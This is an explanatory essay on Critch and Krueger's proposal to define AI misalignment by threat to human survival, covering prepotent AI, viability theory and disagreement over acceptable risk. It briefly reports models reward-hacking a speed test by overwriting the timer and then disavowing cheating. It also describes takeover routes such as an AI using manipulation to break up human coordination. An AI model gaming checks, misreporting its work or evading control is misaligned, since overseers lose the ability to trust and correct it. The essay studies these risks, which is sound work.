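# Defining AI misalignment by threat to human survival rather than mismatch with human values

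## Why define misalignment by human survival at all?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave in line with what people intend or value. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from that. The term covers failures of every size, from a chatbot that gives harmful advice to a hypothetical machine that takes over the planet. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) proposed a narrower definition for AI that would transform the Earth as deeply as humanity has and that no group of people could stop. They called such a system misaligned only if humanity could not survive its deployment.

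Under this definition, a machine that people could survive but not stop would not be misaligned, even if it did many things that nobody wants. The argument for accepting this seemingly odd result begins with how loosely people use the word "misalignment".

### What alignment usually means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Misalignment is a propensity to use those capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The humans in question may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives much the same definition.

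*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that the literature contains many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible. Scientists also know little about what goals or values, if any, present systems have. In practice, much research therefore examines only whether a system behaves as its makers intended.

Even that modest aim is easy to miss. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Critch and Krueger quote, imagined an automated bottle factory programmed to maximise production. It keeps making bottles for six months after the owner should have stopped it, and the unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner. The machinery works perfectly, but it was programmed to maximise production when the owner wanted a profitable business.

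Real AI systems now behave this way. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. On a task to make a piece of code run faster, the post reports 6 such cases in 24 runs. One method was to overwrite the timer that measured the speed. The models had not misread the request. When testers asked, they disavowed cheating, and their answers showed that they could tell what users wanted.

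### Where misalignment begins

The bottle factory and the overwritten timer are clear cases, but many others are not. A spelling checker that marks British spellings as errors departs from what some of its users want, but hardly anyone would call it misaligned. Because people want different things, any system will depart a little from somebody's values. Critch and Krueger asked where one could draw the threshold between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned", which the usual definition doesn't specify.

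Researchers who count misaligned answers decide by convention which ones qualify. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts a coherent answer as misaligned when an automated judge gives it fewer than 30 points out of 100 for agreement with human values. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead counts an answer if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts, but not if it merely expresses a desire for more power. Such conventions are fine for counting answers, but the threshold of 30 could as well have been 25 or 40, because it doesn't correspond to any change in the world.

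Misalignment could also be measured by degree, without drawing a line between aligned and misaligned systems. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) took up Critch and Krueger's question and objected that most earlier work treats misalignment as a global property of a system, often a yes or a no. They define it over a population of humans and AI systems, as the probability that two randomly chosen members hold incompatible goals on some matter. If nine people share a goal and one AI system has an incompatible goal, nine of the 45 possible pairs conflict, so the score is 0.2. If the ten split evenly into two groups with incompatible goals, 25 pairs conflict and the score rises to about 0.56.

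This is a sensible measure of disagreement, and a fuller version weights each matter by how much the members care about it. But it doesn't help much in distinguishing a nuisance from a disaster. The basic score is 0.2 whether the member that disagrees with the rest runs a thermostat or a continent's power grid, and the weights reflect how much the members care, not how much damage the system can do.

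That suggests looking at results instead. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gives an immensely capable system the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth and all its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. The failure of instruction is nearly identical to the one in Wiener's factory story, but everybody dies, whereas in Wiener's story only a business fails. It is far easier to draw a sharp line between the two stories by their outcomes than by the gap between what someone requested and what they wanted.

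Defining misalignment by outcomes also has a problem. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) observes that people already use "misalignment" for both departure from a target and harmful results. He argues that harmful results alone cannot show that a system was misaligned. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, that might reasonably have counted as aligned behaviour. If Transformers later contributed to some severe harm, an outcome-based definition would make the system misaligned in hindsight. Naming the harm in advance partly answers this objection, because nobody can then stretch "unintended" to fit whatever went wrong, but it doesn't settle how far down a chain of consequences to look.

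### Why ARCHES chose extinction

In ARCHES, published in mid-2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger named human extinction as the harm. They examined how each of twenty-nine directions of technical AI research might help humanity survive in the long term, and how it might backfire.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* was written for AI researchers who were already somewhat interested in the subject and wanted to know what technical work it might require. It was not meant to show that AI is likely to cause extinction, or that preventing extinction should come before every other concern. Critch explained in a 2020 podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, that readers who put the risk at 1 per cent and readers who put it at 30 per cent should both be able to use the report, and that arguing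 over the number would only have divided them.

Critch wanted readers to keep extinction itself in view, since earlier research agendas had mostly left it out. Critch said that someone who finds the idea of extinction ridiculous can read all of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known agenda by Dario Amodei and others, without having to think about it.

Critch and Krueger gave two reasons for focusing on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general: "relative concreteness, and agreeability". Discussions in computer science go better with a definite outcome in mind, and talk about future catastrophes in general involves a lot of speculation. Human survival is fairly definite, and most people already think it is important. Critch and Krueger also expected many methods for preventing extinction to help prevent lesser catastrophes, so the focus was less limiting than it seemed.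 In the interview, Critch made the first point more bluntly, saying that computer scientists are allergic to vagueness and that whether humans still exist is about as clear a question as one can find.

These reasons are about how to hold a productive conversation, so they give a research community grounds for picking extinction as its topic even if some other outcome were worse or more probable. Survival may or may not be easier to agree on than values once people with different interests have to settle the details.

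### Transformative and prepotent AI

Testing whether an AI system threatens human survival makes sense only if the system is powerful enough to do so. Critch and Krueger started from the existing idea of *transformative AI*, which came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. AI is transformative if its effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends only on the system's impact, not on its goals or how it works.

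Transformative AI can remain under human control. Critch gives the example of an AI door-to-door salesman that sells solar panels so cheaply that every roof gets them. Fossil fuels become almost unnecessary, states depend less on one another for energy, and geopolitics changes, but people could still stop the sales by agreeing not to answer the door.

For systems without that way out, Critch and Krueger took over an uncommon English word for "very powerful", *prepotent*. An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

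- **Impact.** It would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, at least as significantly as humanity has so far, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
- **Unstoppability.** No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every member of the group suddenly agreed to try. Diverting it into some other transformation does not count as stopping it.

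Critch and Krueger describe prepotent AI as transformative AI that is also unstoppable, and say that its impact condition "roughly" matches that of transformative AI. The match is only rough because, read literally, prepotence requires as much impact on the Earth as humanity has had in total, a higher bar than matching a single revolution, such as the industrial revolution.

Unstoppability is also a strict condition. A technology can be deeply embedded in daily life and still be stoppable. Critch thought that humans could probably give up electricity if they all decided to, though with great difficulty. However, Critch did name this kind of entanglement as a major way in which AI could become prepotent.

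ARCHES describes three capabilities, any of which might make an AI system unstoppable. A system with *technological autonomy* could outdo the world's best scientists and engineers combined, and could expand its operations as irresistibly as human industry has expanded at the expense of other animals. A system with high *replication speed* could copy itself and consume the Earth's resources too fast for anyone to intervene. A system with *social acumen* could manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch found runaway replication less plausible than technological autonomy, but held no strong view.

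None of the three requires *superintelligence*, Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Much of the earlier writing on AI and extinction started from superintelligence, but Critch and Krueger deliberately avoided doing so. A virus can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense, because it only has to get past the immune system. An AI system might likewise need to be overwhelming in only one respect. Critch and Krueger also noted that Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seems to assume a system that behaves roughly like a rational agent, an assumption they preferred to avoid.

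Critch also had a practical motive, which was to keep people from putting off the problem until superintelligence existed. CHAI's notice of 30 May 2020 describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive earlier. Burden et al. report a similar shift in the field towards concepts such as transformative AI, partly because "superintelligence" and related terms are vague, and partly because not every danger depends on such systems.

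### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The field's standard term for the worst outcomes, "existential risk", comes from Nick Bostrom and covers more than extinction. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as a risk that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe could therefore leave billions of people alive. A totalitarian regime that lasted forever might count as one.

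Critch thinks this wider category is important and deserves a name, but keeps "existential risk" for extinction alone and calls the broader class of very large dangers "societal scale risk". People disagree far more about which futures are as bad as extinction than about what counts as extinction, though they can dispute that too, for instance if digital copies of human minds outlived the last biological human. Critch also worries about dividing people who ought to be allies. Those working to prevent a permanent tyranny, or the suffering of vast numbers of sentient machines, should not have to agree on whether such a future is worse than extinction before they can work together.

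The narrower usage has not replaced Bostrom's. Three years after ARCHES, Burden et al. used "AI existential safety" to mean preventing harms at least comparable to extinction in moral significance, the comparison Critch hoped to avoid.

Under the survival definition, a prepotent AI system is misaligned if and only if its deployment would make humanity unable to survive. ARCHES calls such a system "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI, and treats "unsurvivable AI" as another name for the same thing. Critch would have preferred "unsurvivable", but some draft readers preferred "misaligned", which was already widely used in the field. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this choice introduced something the paper had not argued for. Calling a system unsurvivable is a prediction about what would happen to people, whereas saying that misalignment starts at extinction is "kind of a value judgment",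 which Critch named as one of the things to dislike about the paper.

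## Which systems does the survival definition count as misaligned?

Critch and Krueger count a prepotent system as misaligned if its deployment "would bring about conditions under which the human species is unable to survive".

The definition covers only prepotent systems, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot or a coding model that overwrites a timer, and people can still call those misaligned in the usual sense. It concerns the species, so a system that killed nine people in ten but left the rest able to recover would not qualify. It also concerns what people are *able* to do, so a system can qualify while everyone is still alive. It can also cover many machines at once, because Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or come from the same maker.

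Whether a system is misaligned does not depend on what its makers intended. Critch and Krueger classified the ways an unsurvivable system might come into use by whether one team was mainly responsible, whether that team realised the system was or would become prepotent, whether it realised the system was misaligned, and whether it agreed to the release. The answers separate five kinds of accident or crime, and the system is misaligned in all of them. A machine that exterminated humanity would be misaligned even if a group had built it for that purpose and got what they wanted.

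Lucas Perry, who interviewed Critch for the Future of Life Institute, found it a little strange to draw the line at extinction when some futures may be worse. Critch replied that this was why "unsurvivable" was a better word than "misaligned". In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger had already written that work less focused on survival might set another threshold for misalignment and keep "unsurvivable AI" for the category they had defined. Using separate terms seems right. Few people would deny that unsurvivable systems form a category worth naming, and the dispute is over whether any systems outside it should also be called "misaligned".

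### Unsurvivable, prepotent and transformative

Critch and Krueger drew their three categories as nested circles, with unsurvivable AI inside prepotent AI and prepotent AI inside transformative AI. The door-to-door solar salesman belongs in the outermost ring because people could still refuse to answer the door. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that the middle ring could include an unstoppable system that builds infrastructure worldwide to look after people's health and education, perhaps forever. Some people would find this frightening or wrong, but humanity would survive it.

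Losing control of something does not always lead to disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Critch nevertheless thinks that very few of the prepotent systems people could build would be survivable, a claim that needs its own argument.

Critch and Krueger also stated without argument that any unsurvivable system is prepotent. Half of this claim is easy to accept. An unsurvivable change must be unstoppable, because if people could stop or reverse it, they would be able to survive.

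It is harder to show that every unsurvivable system meets the impact condition, which requires the system to change the Earth at least as much as humanity has. Suppose an AI system releases a pathogen that kills every human being but leaves the forests, the oceans and the climate alone. This alters the Earth less than farming has if significance is measured by physical change. But if it is measured by what the change means for people, this is far larger than any change in history, because humans can no longer live on Earth. The claim that unsurvivable systems are automatically prepotent depends on the measure based on people, which nothing in ARCHES rules out. The choice of measure matters little, though, because anyone who prefers the physical one can define unsurvivable AI directly, without using prepotence.

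A system can also be prepotent without being powerful in any ordinary sense. For example, a faulty early-warning program could mistake a flock of birds for an attack and set off a nuclear war that nobody survives. Whether the program counts as prepotent depends on when it is assessed, because anyone with access could unplug it on the day it is installed, but nobody can stop it once the missiles are in the air, perhaps twenty years later.

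### When a system becomes misaligned

Critch and Krueger dealt with dates by defining three "deployment events", one for each category. Each event occurs either when somebody deploys a technology that already belongs to the category or when a technology already in use enters it. They counted the later change as a deployment because the resulting loss of control may be much the same as if the system had been prepotent from the start.

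The events differ in what people can still do afterwards:

| Event | What people can still do |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI deployment | Possibly stop or reverse the transformation |
| Prepotent AI deployment | Possibly steer the transformation, but not stop or reverse it |
| Unsurvivable AI deployment | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

Because the categories are nested, the events must happen in this order, though two or all three may coincide. In symbols, *T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(unsurvivable). With the early-warning program, all three happen on the day of the launch.

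The gaps between the events can also be long, and the later events can happen without anyone intending them. In an example from ARCHES, one group deploys a powerful system that manages machine-learning work online but lacks some important cognitive ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm, which the system discovers and uses to acquire the missing ability, becoming prepotent. Neither group deployed a prepotent system in the ordinary sense of "deployed".

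In an example Critch gave the Future of Life Institute, a technology becomes unsurvivable in 2085 if human survival becomes impossible that year. The deaths themselves may come much later.

### A formal reading

Critch and Krueger did not put any of this into mathematics. A branch of mathematics called *viability theory*, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and others have developed since the 1970s, offers a natural way to do so. It studies whether a changing system can stay within given limits. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, summed it up in two conditions:

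*x*′(*t*) ∈ *F*(*x*(*t*)) and *x*(*t*) ∈ *K*.

Here *x*(*t*) is the state of the system at time *t*. The set *F*(*x*) contains the directions in which the system could move from state *x*. There is usually more than one, for instance because someone can act on the system in different ways. *K* is the set of acceptable states. The *viability kernel* of *K* is the set of starting points in *K* from which at least one possible future stays in *K* forever. From any other starting point in *K*, every possible future eventually leaves *K*.

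The kernel can be a good deal smaller than *K*. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, worked through the case of a lake that receives phosphorus from nearby farms. Two numbers describe the state: *L*, the rate at which phosphorus enters the lake, and *P*, its concentration in the water. A state is acceptable if *L* is high enough for farming to continue and *P* is low enough for the water to stay clear. Farmers and officials can raise or lower *L*, but only at a limited speed. The concentration then changes according to

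d*P*/d*t* = −*bP* + *L* + *rP*^*q*/(*m*^*q* + *P*^*q*).

The first term is phosphorus that settles or flows out, and the last is phosphorus that the lake recycles, which rises steeply around the concentration *m*. In one of the states that Alvarez and colleagues marked, the lake is still clear but already outside the kernel, because the concentration will pass the limit even if the farmers cut back as fast as they can.

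To apply this to the survival definition, let *x* describe the whole world, including any AI systems at work in it. Let *K* be the set of states in which humans are alive, and let the available actions be whatever people could do. The kernel, Viab(*K*), is the set of states from which some course of human action keeps humanity alive. A deployment is unsurvivable if it moves the world out of Viab(*K*), even if nobody dies immediately.

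Critch and Krueger might not accept every consequence of this interpretation, but it agrees with their statement that humanity can no longer prevent extinction after an unsurvivable deployment. It also resembles a comparison Critch drew for the Future of Life Institute between humanity and a self-driving car. Humanity is safe while it stays in the region of its state space where humans exist, just as the car is safe while it stays in the region where it is on the road and not overheating.

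Whether a system counts as prepotent depends on which actions people "could" take. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that a system with enough social acumen could use whispers, threats and offers to break up every attempt to coordinate against it, even if everybody wanted it to stop. If every physically possible action counted, such a system would not be prepotent, because people could switch it off together. So the definition has to count only the actions that people could carry through while the system interferes.

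The formal reading also makes misalignment permanent. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a paper on machine learning by trial and error, a path that leaves the kernel can return only after passing through the failure states.

A system cannot change from unsurvivable to survivable, because humanity would have to die out and then come back. If a system would later change its behaviour in a way that let people live, it was survivable from the start.

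### Boundary cases

Suppose an unstoppable machine economy is using up the oxygen in the atmosphere, and the air will last another fifty years. People still go to work, raise children and hold elections. Under the survival definition, the machine economy becomes misaligned when nobody can prevent human extinction any longer, rather than when the last person suffocates. This seems right, since the earlier date matters more to anyone who wants to prevent it.

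However, that date is easy to get wrong. Alvarez and colleagues list three ways to rescue a lake that is outside the kernel: accept a wider range of states, find stronger measures, or change how the lake itself works. For people, a stronger measure might be a sealed city that makes its own oxygen. If people would manage to build such cities in the fifty years they have left, they were never doomed, however hopeless things looked. People are therefore "unable to survive" only if nothing they could still come to do would save them, including things nobody has thought of yet.

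Suppose instead that life with AI companions is so pleasant that people stop having children, although nothing prevents them. Critch and Krueger's term *extinctive AI* covers such cases. When an extinctive system is not unsurvivable, humanity goes extinct even though people could have saved themselves at any point before the end. A diagram by Aubin and colleagues happens to show the difference. It has one starting point in *K* from which every path leaves *K*, and another from which one path stays inside and another leaves. An unsurvivable system puts humanity at the first point, while a system that is only extinctive leaves it at the second, and people then take the path out of *K*.

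Critch and Krueger placed these extinctive systems between prepotent and unsurvivable AI and then set them aside, partly because they suspected that prepotent systems might be unsurvivable by default. But if people could switch the companions off whenever they liked, they would not be prepotent either. Humanity could then die out with the help of a technology that the survival definition does not count as misaligned.

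The dwindling case is also somewhat awkward for the formal reading. Decades before the last person dies, everyone left will be too old to have children. From then on no choice can save the species, so the world has left the kernel, and the companions seem to have become unsurvivable after all. Critch and Krueger would presumably disagree, because they describe wilful extinction as a case in which humanity's habitat is never unsurvivable, and the Earth would still suit a younger population.

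Whether people can survive a technology depends on their own condition as well as their habitat. Critch and Krueger describe a deployed technology that becomes unsurvivable because humanity grows weaker, for instance through a war that destroys resources or the ability to coordinate. An unstoppable industrial system might pollute every river while people get by with purification plants. If a war destroyed the plants, nobody could live with the system any more, even though the system itself had not changed. In the formal reading, the kernel has shrunk until the world lies outside it. *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to drugs against ageing, makes the general point that a kernel expands as more interventions become available and contracts as they disappear.

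The war and the dwindling differ in what finally kills people. After the war, people die from the AI system's pollution, whereas the childless population dies of old age. To capture this difference, the formal reading needs the extra condition that the system's own effects make survival impossible.

The industrial system can become misaligned because of a war it did not start, which may seem unfair. Critch and Krueger add that this happens only if the system fails to adjust to humanity's weakness, so a system that cut its pollution when the plants went down could have remained survivable. Still, a system can become misaligned without any change to its code, because misalignment in this sense is a relation between a system and the people who have to live with it. This is another reason to prefer the word "unsurvivable", since whether people can survive a winter also depends on what they have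 to burn.

The last case is a future in which no biological humans remain but digital emulations of human minds carry on. Critch and Krueger mention two versions. In Hans Moravec's, people replace themselves with emulations. In Robin Hanson's, the economy runs on emulations modified and selected for useful work. Critch and Krueger decline to say whether humanity would then be extinct, because they think the answer would make little difference to most present approaches to safety.

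In the formal reading, a system that forcibly and irreversibly converted everybody into software would be survivable if the resulting future lies inside *K* and unsurvivable if it does not. If people converted themselves by choice and could stop, the system would at most be extinctive. No further fact about the system could settle whether such a future lies inside *K*, because the disagreement is about what a human being is.

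### What the definition leaves open

Critch and Krueger left open the exact meaning of "bring about". In their example, System A builds System B, which then makes the world unsurvivable, and the open question is whether System A brought that about. They noted that anyone making a scientific claim that a system will *not* bring about unsurvivable conditions must first settle on a meaning.

If a system counts as misaligned whenever extinction would not have happened without it, very many systems qualify, including the published algorithm that supplied the missing ability in the earlier example. If only the last system in the chain counts, a machine could avoid the label by building another machine to do the damage. The formal reading suggests a better test, which is to find the step at which the world left the kernel. That step came with System B if people could still have prevented B after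 System A was running, and with System A if they could not.

That answer also has the odd consequence that a system that would have killed everyone by itself is not misaligned if it arrives a week after another system has doomed humanity. By then the world has already left the kernel, so no later system can push it out. One could repair this by asking what each system would have done in a world that was still safe, but then the definition would concern an imagined deployment rather than the real one.

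The definition also sets no time limit. Read literally, survival means survival forever, and the ordinary viability kernel has no time limit either. But humans probably cannot survive forever, no matter what they do. If so, the kernel is empty, no deployment can push the world out of it, and no system is ever misaligned. Critch and Krueger were asking about risks from AI development over the next century, but their definition does not include that time frame. If it had a limit of a hundred years, a system that made extinction certain in a hundred and fifty would not count as misaligned.

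The mathematical paper *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* offers a way around this. It also considers cases in which nothing can stay in *K* forever, and identifies the states from which the longest "life expectation" in *K* is possible. For humanity, one could ask how much a deployment shortens the longest survival that people could otherwise have secured. A fall from millions of years to two centuries would be hard to excuse under any sensible standard, but somebody would still have to decide how large a fall is too large.

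The same difficulty is sharper when survival is a matter of probability. Suppose that after a deployment, even if people did everything right, humanity would have one chance in ten of surviving. Is it "unable to survive"? Aubin and colleagues distinguish between handling uncertainty in the worst case and handling it on average, and the answer depends heavily on which is used. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) uses a worst-case standard, in which a state belongs to the kernel only if a single strategy keeps the epidemic within limits in every scenario considered, up to a fixed date. By that standard, humanity is outside the kernel if it has one chance in ten of surviving, and also if it has 999 chances in a thousand, as long as the remaining scenario is among those considered.

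*Viability of Future Actions* uses a kernel of states from which an agent can avoid failure "almost surely" (with probability one). This standard is nearly as demanding. The present world may already be outside such a kernel, before anyone deploys an AI system, because an asteroid that nobody could deflect might hit it. At the other extreme, if any chance of survival is enough, a machine that would kill everyone in 99 cases out of 100 does not count as misaligned.

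Critch and Krueger cannot have wanted either extreme, so a usable definition needs a threshold between them. A system would then count as unsurvivable if the chance of human survival fell below some level even when people did the best they could. The idea of extinction doesn't determine that level. It could be 50 per cent or 10 per cent, and the choice would be as much a convention as the cut-off score for a misaligned chatbot answer, although this threshold at least applies to the chance of a definite event.

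## Is survival easier to agree on than human values?

Any AI system powerful enough to threaten everybody will have many stakeholders. Critch and Krueger expected outside groups to seek a share in controlling it, and those groups will want different things. A system with one user can at least aim at what that user wants, but a system serving all of humanity has no single set of preferences to aim at, because people's preferences are, as ARCHES puts it, "ill-defined, plastic, and not in universal agreement".

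Critch and Krueger therefore looked for something that people could agree to avoid. They thought people could disagree widely about what it would mean for a system to be aligned with all of humanity, but would largely agree that an unsurvivable world would be bad. When a system has many stakeholders, "misaligned" may be a more useful word than "aligned", since people can agree that the system has failed without agreeing on what success would have been. They also argued that a system that benefits all of humanity, on any widely acceptable definition of "benefit", should preserve humanity's ability to avoid extinction.

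Even people who all want to maximise human welfare can have very different ideas of what that means. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares three standard ways of combining people's welfare into one measure. An AI system that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare might keep the population small, by birth control or even by killing. One that maximised the welfare of the worst-off person would redistribute consumption until everyone had the same amount.

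### A vote on the future

Suppose three stakeholders have to choose between a huge population (A), a small, rich one (B) and an equal one (C). They rank the options like this:

| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | Extinction |
| 2 | B | C | A | Extinction |
| 3 | C | A | B | Extinction |

Stakeholders 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. Whichever future the group picks, two of the three stakeholders would prefer a different one. This is called the Condorcet paradox. However, all three stakeholders prefer each of the other options to extinction.

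Changing the voting rule would not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The second is that the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two, and the third is that no single member may always get their way. The first condition is enough to put extinction last when everyone ranks it last, but Arrow's theorem still applies to the three remaining options, A, B and C.

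So the group can rule out extinction without settling anything else. A system that imposed A on everyone would pass the survival test, even though stakeholders 2 and 3 both prefer C.

The vote also doesn't show that the definition should single out extinction. If all three stakeholders ranked some fifth outcome below A, B and C, it would lose just as heavily. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that almost everybody might judge many other outcomes to be worse than the present state of the world. Agreement alone therefore can't justify choosing extinction over a broader list of unacceptable outcomes, so Critch and Krueger need their other reason, that extinction is more concrete.

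The argument holds as long as there is at least one attainable future that everyone prefers to extinction, even if some people don't rank extinction last. Suppose stakeholder 1 would rather see humanity end than live under C. Everyone still prefers A and B to extinction, so the group can still rule extinction out.

But now suppose each stakeholder thinks their third choice is worse than extinction. Each of the three futures still beats extinction by two votes to one, but there is no longer any future that everybody prefers to extinction. This could happen among bitter enemies who would each rather see everyone dead than the other side in charge forever.

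### People who welcome successors

Some people may not rank extinction as the worst outcome because they expect something better to follow. Critch told the Future of Life Institute about AI researchers who say that humanity will of course go extinct, and that their field's job is to build smarter machines that will replace us and be better than us. Critch's very rough impression in 2020 was that a double-digit percentage of researchers reacted this way. Critch called the attitude defeatist. Lucas Perry, the interviewer, remarked that some people consider such a replacement an aligned outcome.

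People who welcome humanity's replacement by AI challenge the argument from agreement in a way that defeatists don't, since someone can expect extinction and still think it terrible. The best-known defender of replacement is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton proposed seeing AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step" and said that, if it is, people should embrace it with courage and pride. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a similar talk, in which Sutton argued that humans are not the final or ultimate beings and that AI's achievements extend our civilisation's progress. Sutton also warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, since they might eventually assert themselves as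 our "successors".

The appeal to inevitability is weak, because people seek medical treatment even though they will eventually die. The appeal to continuity is more serious. If humanity matters because of its knowledge and curiosity, machines might carry these on much as children do, and few parents object to being outlived. But parents don't normally have to die to make room for their children, and someone who values human lives for their own sake would not agree that preserving human achievements makes up for the loss of those lives.

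People can also welcome successors to humanity without wanting humans to die. Sutton's talk also called for decentralised cooperation instead of control based on fear, which would make little sense if one side were about to disappear. Sutton would probably not count the end of human dominance as a failure, but it is less clear what he would say if humans and their successors could not both survive.

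Critch and Krueger claimed a great deal of agreement, not unanimity, so a few dissenters don't refute them. Dissenters matter more if they are the ones building AI systems. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a forum post about the ideology of "successionism", asks what good it would do to prove that humans should keep power if the founders and employees of AI companies disagreed and carried on.

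### When extinction is only a risk

A much more common disagreement arises among people who all want humanity to survive. Realistically, they would disagree about whether to accept a system that would probably bring great benefits but might kill everyone, since the world is unlikely to be offered a choice between paradise and certain extinction.

Critch said that some people would happily take a 1 per cent chance of dying to double their lifespan, while others find that risk frightening and are content with 80 years. Critch concluded that people will also disagree a good deal about which risks to society as a whole are worth taking.

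A little arithmetic shows why. Give extinction a value of 0, going without the new technology a value of *V*₀, and success a higher value of *V*₁. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the gamble has a higher expected value than going without when (1 − *p*)*V*₁ > *V*₀, or

*p* < 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁.

Two people who both rank extinction as the worst outcome can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept. Someone who thinks success would be twice as good as the present should accept any risk below 50 per cent, while someone who thinks the present is already 99.5 per cent as good as success should refuse any risk above half a per cent.

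Members of the public do seem to divide in this way. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The question is close to Critch's example, although a catastrophe need not mean extinction. Respondents agreed more about waiting, with 80 per cent saying they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

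At the other extreme, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today, who on average have about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would let doctors keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once would then increase life expectancy if the risk of immediate universal death were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the maximum risk would be a third. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline the gamble will die anyway.

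The 97 per cent risk is the break-even point for expected years of life, and Bostrom does not recommend launching at a risk that high when waiting would make AI safer. When the model includes safety progress, the best delay is often a few years. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, cares about living longer and worries about being killed by AI before turning 65.

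Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss is much of what makes extinction different from a large number of deaths. If everyone alive took Critch's gamble separately, about 80 million people would die and humanity would go on. If everyone shared a single gamble instead, each person's risk would be the same, but there would be a 1% chance that nobody was left. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may be more willing to risk their own deaths than humanity's, because having children offers some insurance against their own deaths but not against extinction.

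### How much risk would a planner accept?

Growiec and Prettner put the same trade-off into an economic model. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to let AI take over the economy's important decisions, a step they expect to be irreversible. Without the takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year and AI poses no threat to survival. If the planner allows the takeover, everyone dies at once with probability *p*, and otherwise consumption grows much faster forever, by 30 per cent a year in the main case.

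The planner values consumption *C*, measured as a multiple of what people need to subsist, by the formula

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−*θ*) − 1)/(1 − *θ*),

or by the logarithm of *C* when *θ* = 1. The number *θ* measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. The planner adds up *u*(*C*) over all future years, giving less weight to later ones at a discount rate *ρ*, and counts the years after extinction as zero. This produces a total for each future, and the highest tolerable risk is again 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁.

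With *θ* = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner would accept a risk of up to 0.28 per cent. (One passage in the paper misprints the probability 0.0028 as 0.0028 per cent.) Growiec and Prettner consider a *θ* of 1.5 a realistic degree of risk aversion, but they also report results for other values between 0.7 and 2, a range they say covers the reasonable estimates. The middle column below gives their results. The right-hand column applies the same formula to a population that starts out less rich.

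| Risk aversion *θ* | Tolerable risk in the published model | Tolerable risk if people now consume 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 0.5% |

Moving *θ* from 1 to 2 cuts the tolerable risk by a factor of almost 40,000. When *θ* is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so enough growth can make up for a large risk of losing everything. Above 1, utility has a ceiling, and people may already be close to it. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to subsist. At *θ* = 1.5, this gives them 99.5 per cent of the highest possible utility, so a sensible planner would risk little for the remaining half a per cent. The growth rate matters far less, since raising it from 5 to 40 per cent a year only increases the tolerable risk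 from 0.11 to 0.30 per cent.

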